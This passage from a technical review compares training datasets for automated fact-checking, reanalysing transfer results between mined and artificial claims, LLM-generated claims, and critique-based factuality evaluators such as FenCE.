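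The comparison is only partly about mined data, because PUBHEALTH is the only dataset in the table with verdicts mined from fact-checking sites. "Natural" describes where a claim came from, not who labelled it. Annotators labelled the evidence in Climate-FEVER, and experts wrote SciFact's claims.

#### The test with 800 examples

The artificial datasets are also far larger, so Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 training examples from each dataset. They report that models trained on natural claims then transferred slightly better than those trained on artificial ones, and conclude that size explains much of FEVER's advantage.

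Their published scores don't support a conclusion about the type of claim. The last row below gives the approximate macro-F1 of a model that always answers "supported", calculated from the share of claims with that label.

| Training data (800 examples) | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PUBHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 13.7 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| VitaminC | 13.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Always "supported" | 13 | 20 | 25 |

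The match is so close that both models must have answered "supported" almost every time. The model trained on 800 Climate-FEVER examples scored 2.5 on PUBHEALTH, which is what a model would get by always answering "not enough info". RoBERTa-large evidently learned very little from 800 examples of some datasets, so the test can't show which type of claim is better for training.

In another experiment, which offers a better comparison, they dropped the "not enough info" claims and trained models to choose between "supported" and "refuted". One artificial dataset, FoolMeTwice, is close to PUBHEALTH in size, with 10,419 training claims that people wrote while playing a game. The model trained on FoolMeTwice had an F1 of 78.2 on Climate-FEVER and 84.2 on SciFact, compared with 61.8 and 71.0 for the model trained on PUBHEALTH. Size therefore can't explain the whole advantage of artificial claims.

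#### Why PUBHEALTH is a poor stand-in for mined data

PUBHEALTH's low scores may be due more to how Pan and colleagues used it than to mined labels in general. They gave the model the journalist's explanation as evidence. That explanation usually states the conclusion, so a model can learn to recognise a stated verdict and then struggle with Climate-FEVER, where it has to compare a claim with sentences from Wikipedia. FoolMeTwice also uses Wikipedia sentences, which gives it an advantage on that test.

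Only 4 per cent of PUBHEALTH's claims are labelled "not enough info", compared with 35 per cent in SciFact and 64 per cent in Climate-FEVER. A model trained on PUBHEALTH therefore has little chance to learn that label, and a model that uses it too readily does badly on PUBHEALTH. By Kotonya and Toni's counts, fewer than half of PUBHEALTH's claims come from fact-checking organisations. A fairer test would use premise evidence, as in WatClaimCheck.

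Training on FEVER, in which a model learns to compare short claims with Wikipedia sentences, doesn't seem to help much with predicting fact-checkers' verdicts either. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on FEVER and then on 150 SciFact examples, it scored 76.4 on SciFact, compared with 33.4 without FEVER. But when they used 150 PUBHEALTH examples instead, it scored 40.9 on PUBHEALTH, slightly below the 43.6 without FEVER. Hanselowski and colleagues had also found no significant gain from training on FEVER before the Snopes corpus, or on the Snopes corpus before FEVER.

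### Newer studies with language models

Researchers still often train language models on artificial claims when they want them to read evidence closely. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes models trained only on FEVER, chosen for its scale, and tested on scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on five test sets from domains it had not trained on. This is good evidence that the skill transfers, but two of the five sets come from SciFact and two from VitaminC, so most of the sets contain claims that people wrote for datasets. The result doesn't show how the model would handle the rumours that fact-checkers examine.

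Mined explanations can also help with a different task, in which a model must produce a verdict and an explanation from the claim alone. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for this task on claims and human-written explanations from fact-checking sites. On RAW-FC, a dataset with three labels, the model reached a macro-F1 of 60.6 per cent, compared with 44.4 for ChatGPT without such training. Also adjusting the model's internal activity raised its score to 65.0. The researchers found that training without evidence suited their approach better, because evidence could add noise.

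That is a large gain from cheap data, but a model without evidence can rely only on its memory and the claim's wording. On FEVER, by contrast, a model does better if it reads the evidence. A verifier that has to recognise familiar rumours and check new claims might benefit from both kinds of data.

Usmanova and colleagues give a reason not to judge any training set by a single test. The system with the best macro-F1 on SciFact, 70 per cent, scored only 31 per cent on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific papers. A classifier that read only the posts had the highest accuracy there, 61.8 per cent, so annotated datasets can contain shortcuts too.

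#### Claims that models write

Language models can now do much of the writing that FEVER's annotators did. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) had GPT-4o read summaries of long documents and write claims that the documents supported, contradicted or didn't mention. Annotators checked 540 of these claims and agreed with 97 to 99 per cent of the labels of each type. Training on the claims modestly improved verification, especially when the researchers added them to human-written datasets. Mixing contradicted and unmentioned claims worked better than using unmentioned ones alone.

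Pan and colleagues tried something similar with BART, an older and much smaller model, and found that around 30 per cent of its claims didn't match the intended label. Even so, a verifier trained on claims that BART wrote from PUBHEALTH's evidence texts scored 69.8 on PUBHEALTH, close to the 72.1 from training on the original claims and labels. Generated labels have clearly improved since then, but the claims are still based on documents the model has just read, so they share FEVER's main weakness of not resembling what people spread online.

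#### A fair comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of who gave the verdict, because the datasets also differ in size, topic, evidence and type of claim. Any of these differences could account for the results.

AVeriTeC could support a much cleaner test, because each of its claims has both a published rating from a fact-check and a verdict from annotators. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same claims and evidence, one with the journalists' ratings and one with the annotators' verdicts, and test both on claims labelled by a third group. They would first have to recover the ratings of claims from articles that covered several, and map all the ratings onto AVeriTeC's four labels. If the two copies performed about equally well, there would be little reason to pay for new verdicts, although the evidence might still be worth paying for.

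### Critiques from human judgements: FenCE

Annotators could write critiques as well as labels. They would find and explain the real errors in text that a model had produced, so the critiques wouldn't be limited to errors that a rule can insert. But this is slower than choosing a label, and most existing datasets contain only labels. AVeriTeC's justifications are similar to critiques, since annotators wrote them from the evidence alone, but they explain verdicts on public claims and don't criticise generated text. If a critique cost as much as an AVeriTeC record, 10,000 of them would cost about €90,000.

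Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a critique model, FenCE, on public datasets in which annotators had judged whether statements in summaries, answers and dialogues agreed with a source document. To add critiques, the team gave each statement and its document to Llama 3 70B, which wrote a critique and then chose a label. They kept the critique if this label matched the annotators' label and discarded the example if it didn't.

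This produced critiques for 77.2 per cent of the examples. The team also used a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph to find more documents about the same statements, and kept those that led Llama 3 70B to the annotators' label. In a manual check, 43 of 45 critiques were accurate.

| | MisMitiFact | FenCE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors come from | swaps and rewrites of journalists' explanations | mostly text that models had written |
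| What determines the label | the rule that made the error | annotators' judgements |
| Who words the critique | a template, which Gemini completes for topic errors | Llama 3 70B |

FenCE therefore trains on real model errors, which are the main thing MisMitiFact's data lack. These errors also aren't limited to numbers, names and topics.

#### Labels or critiques?

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of FenCE from Llama 3 8B and tested them on ten datasets with human labels. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

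| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained for the task | 66.4% |
| Trained on the human labels only | 71.8% |
| Trained with critiques | 73.7% |
| Trained with critiques and extra documents | 74.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, which wrote the critiques | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

The human labels account for 5.4 points of the total gain of 8.3, and the critiques for 1.9. Even those 1.9 points may not all come from the critiques. When Xie and colleagues discarded examples on which Llama 3 70B disagreed with the annotators, they also removed some mislabelled ones, which they suggest explains a large improvement on one of the ten datasets. Training on the same filtered examples without the critiques would separate the two effects.

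The filter also has drawbacks. A model that chooses among three labels can pick the right one for a bad reason, so some faulty critiques will pass. The filter also discards every error that Llama 3 70B fails to recognise, and a critique model could learn the most from those errors. The finished 8-billion-parameter model still outperformed Llama 3 70B, probably because the human labels corrected some of the larger model's biases.

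MisMitiFact's results can't be added to the table because Xu and colleagues measured the quality of revised replies, not how often the critiques were right. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on equal numbers of swapped explanations, FenCE examples and human-written critiques, then count how many real errors each version found and how many correct statements it rejected. The nearest evidence is Goyal and Durrett's work on summaries, where neither training on artificial errors nor training on human labels was better for both kinds of text.

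#### Using published verdicts as the filter

Fact-checks could replace annotators in FenCE's method. A language model would read a public claim and the documents the journalist cited, write a critique of the claim and give a verdict. Researchers would keep the critique if the verdict matched the published one. This would provide fluent, varied critiques without new labelling.

The filter would be weak, however, because fact-checkers rate so few claims true. If 92 per cent of the claims are rated less than true and the filter checks only whether the model correctly judges a claim true or not, a model that found fault with every claim would pass 92 per cent of the time, even if its reasons were wrong. Adding corrected claims until half the set was true would reduce this to 50 per cent. Requiring the critique to identify the fault given in the journalist's explanation would be stricter, and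 a second language model could make that comparison.
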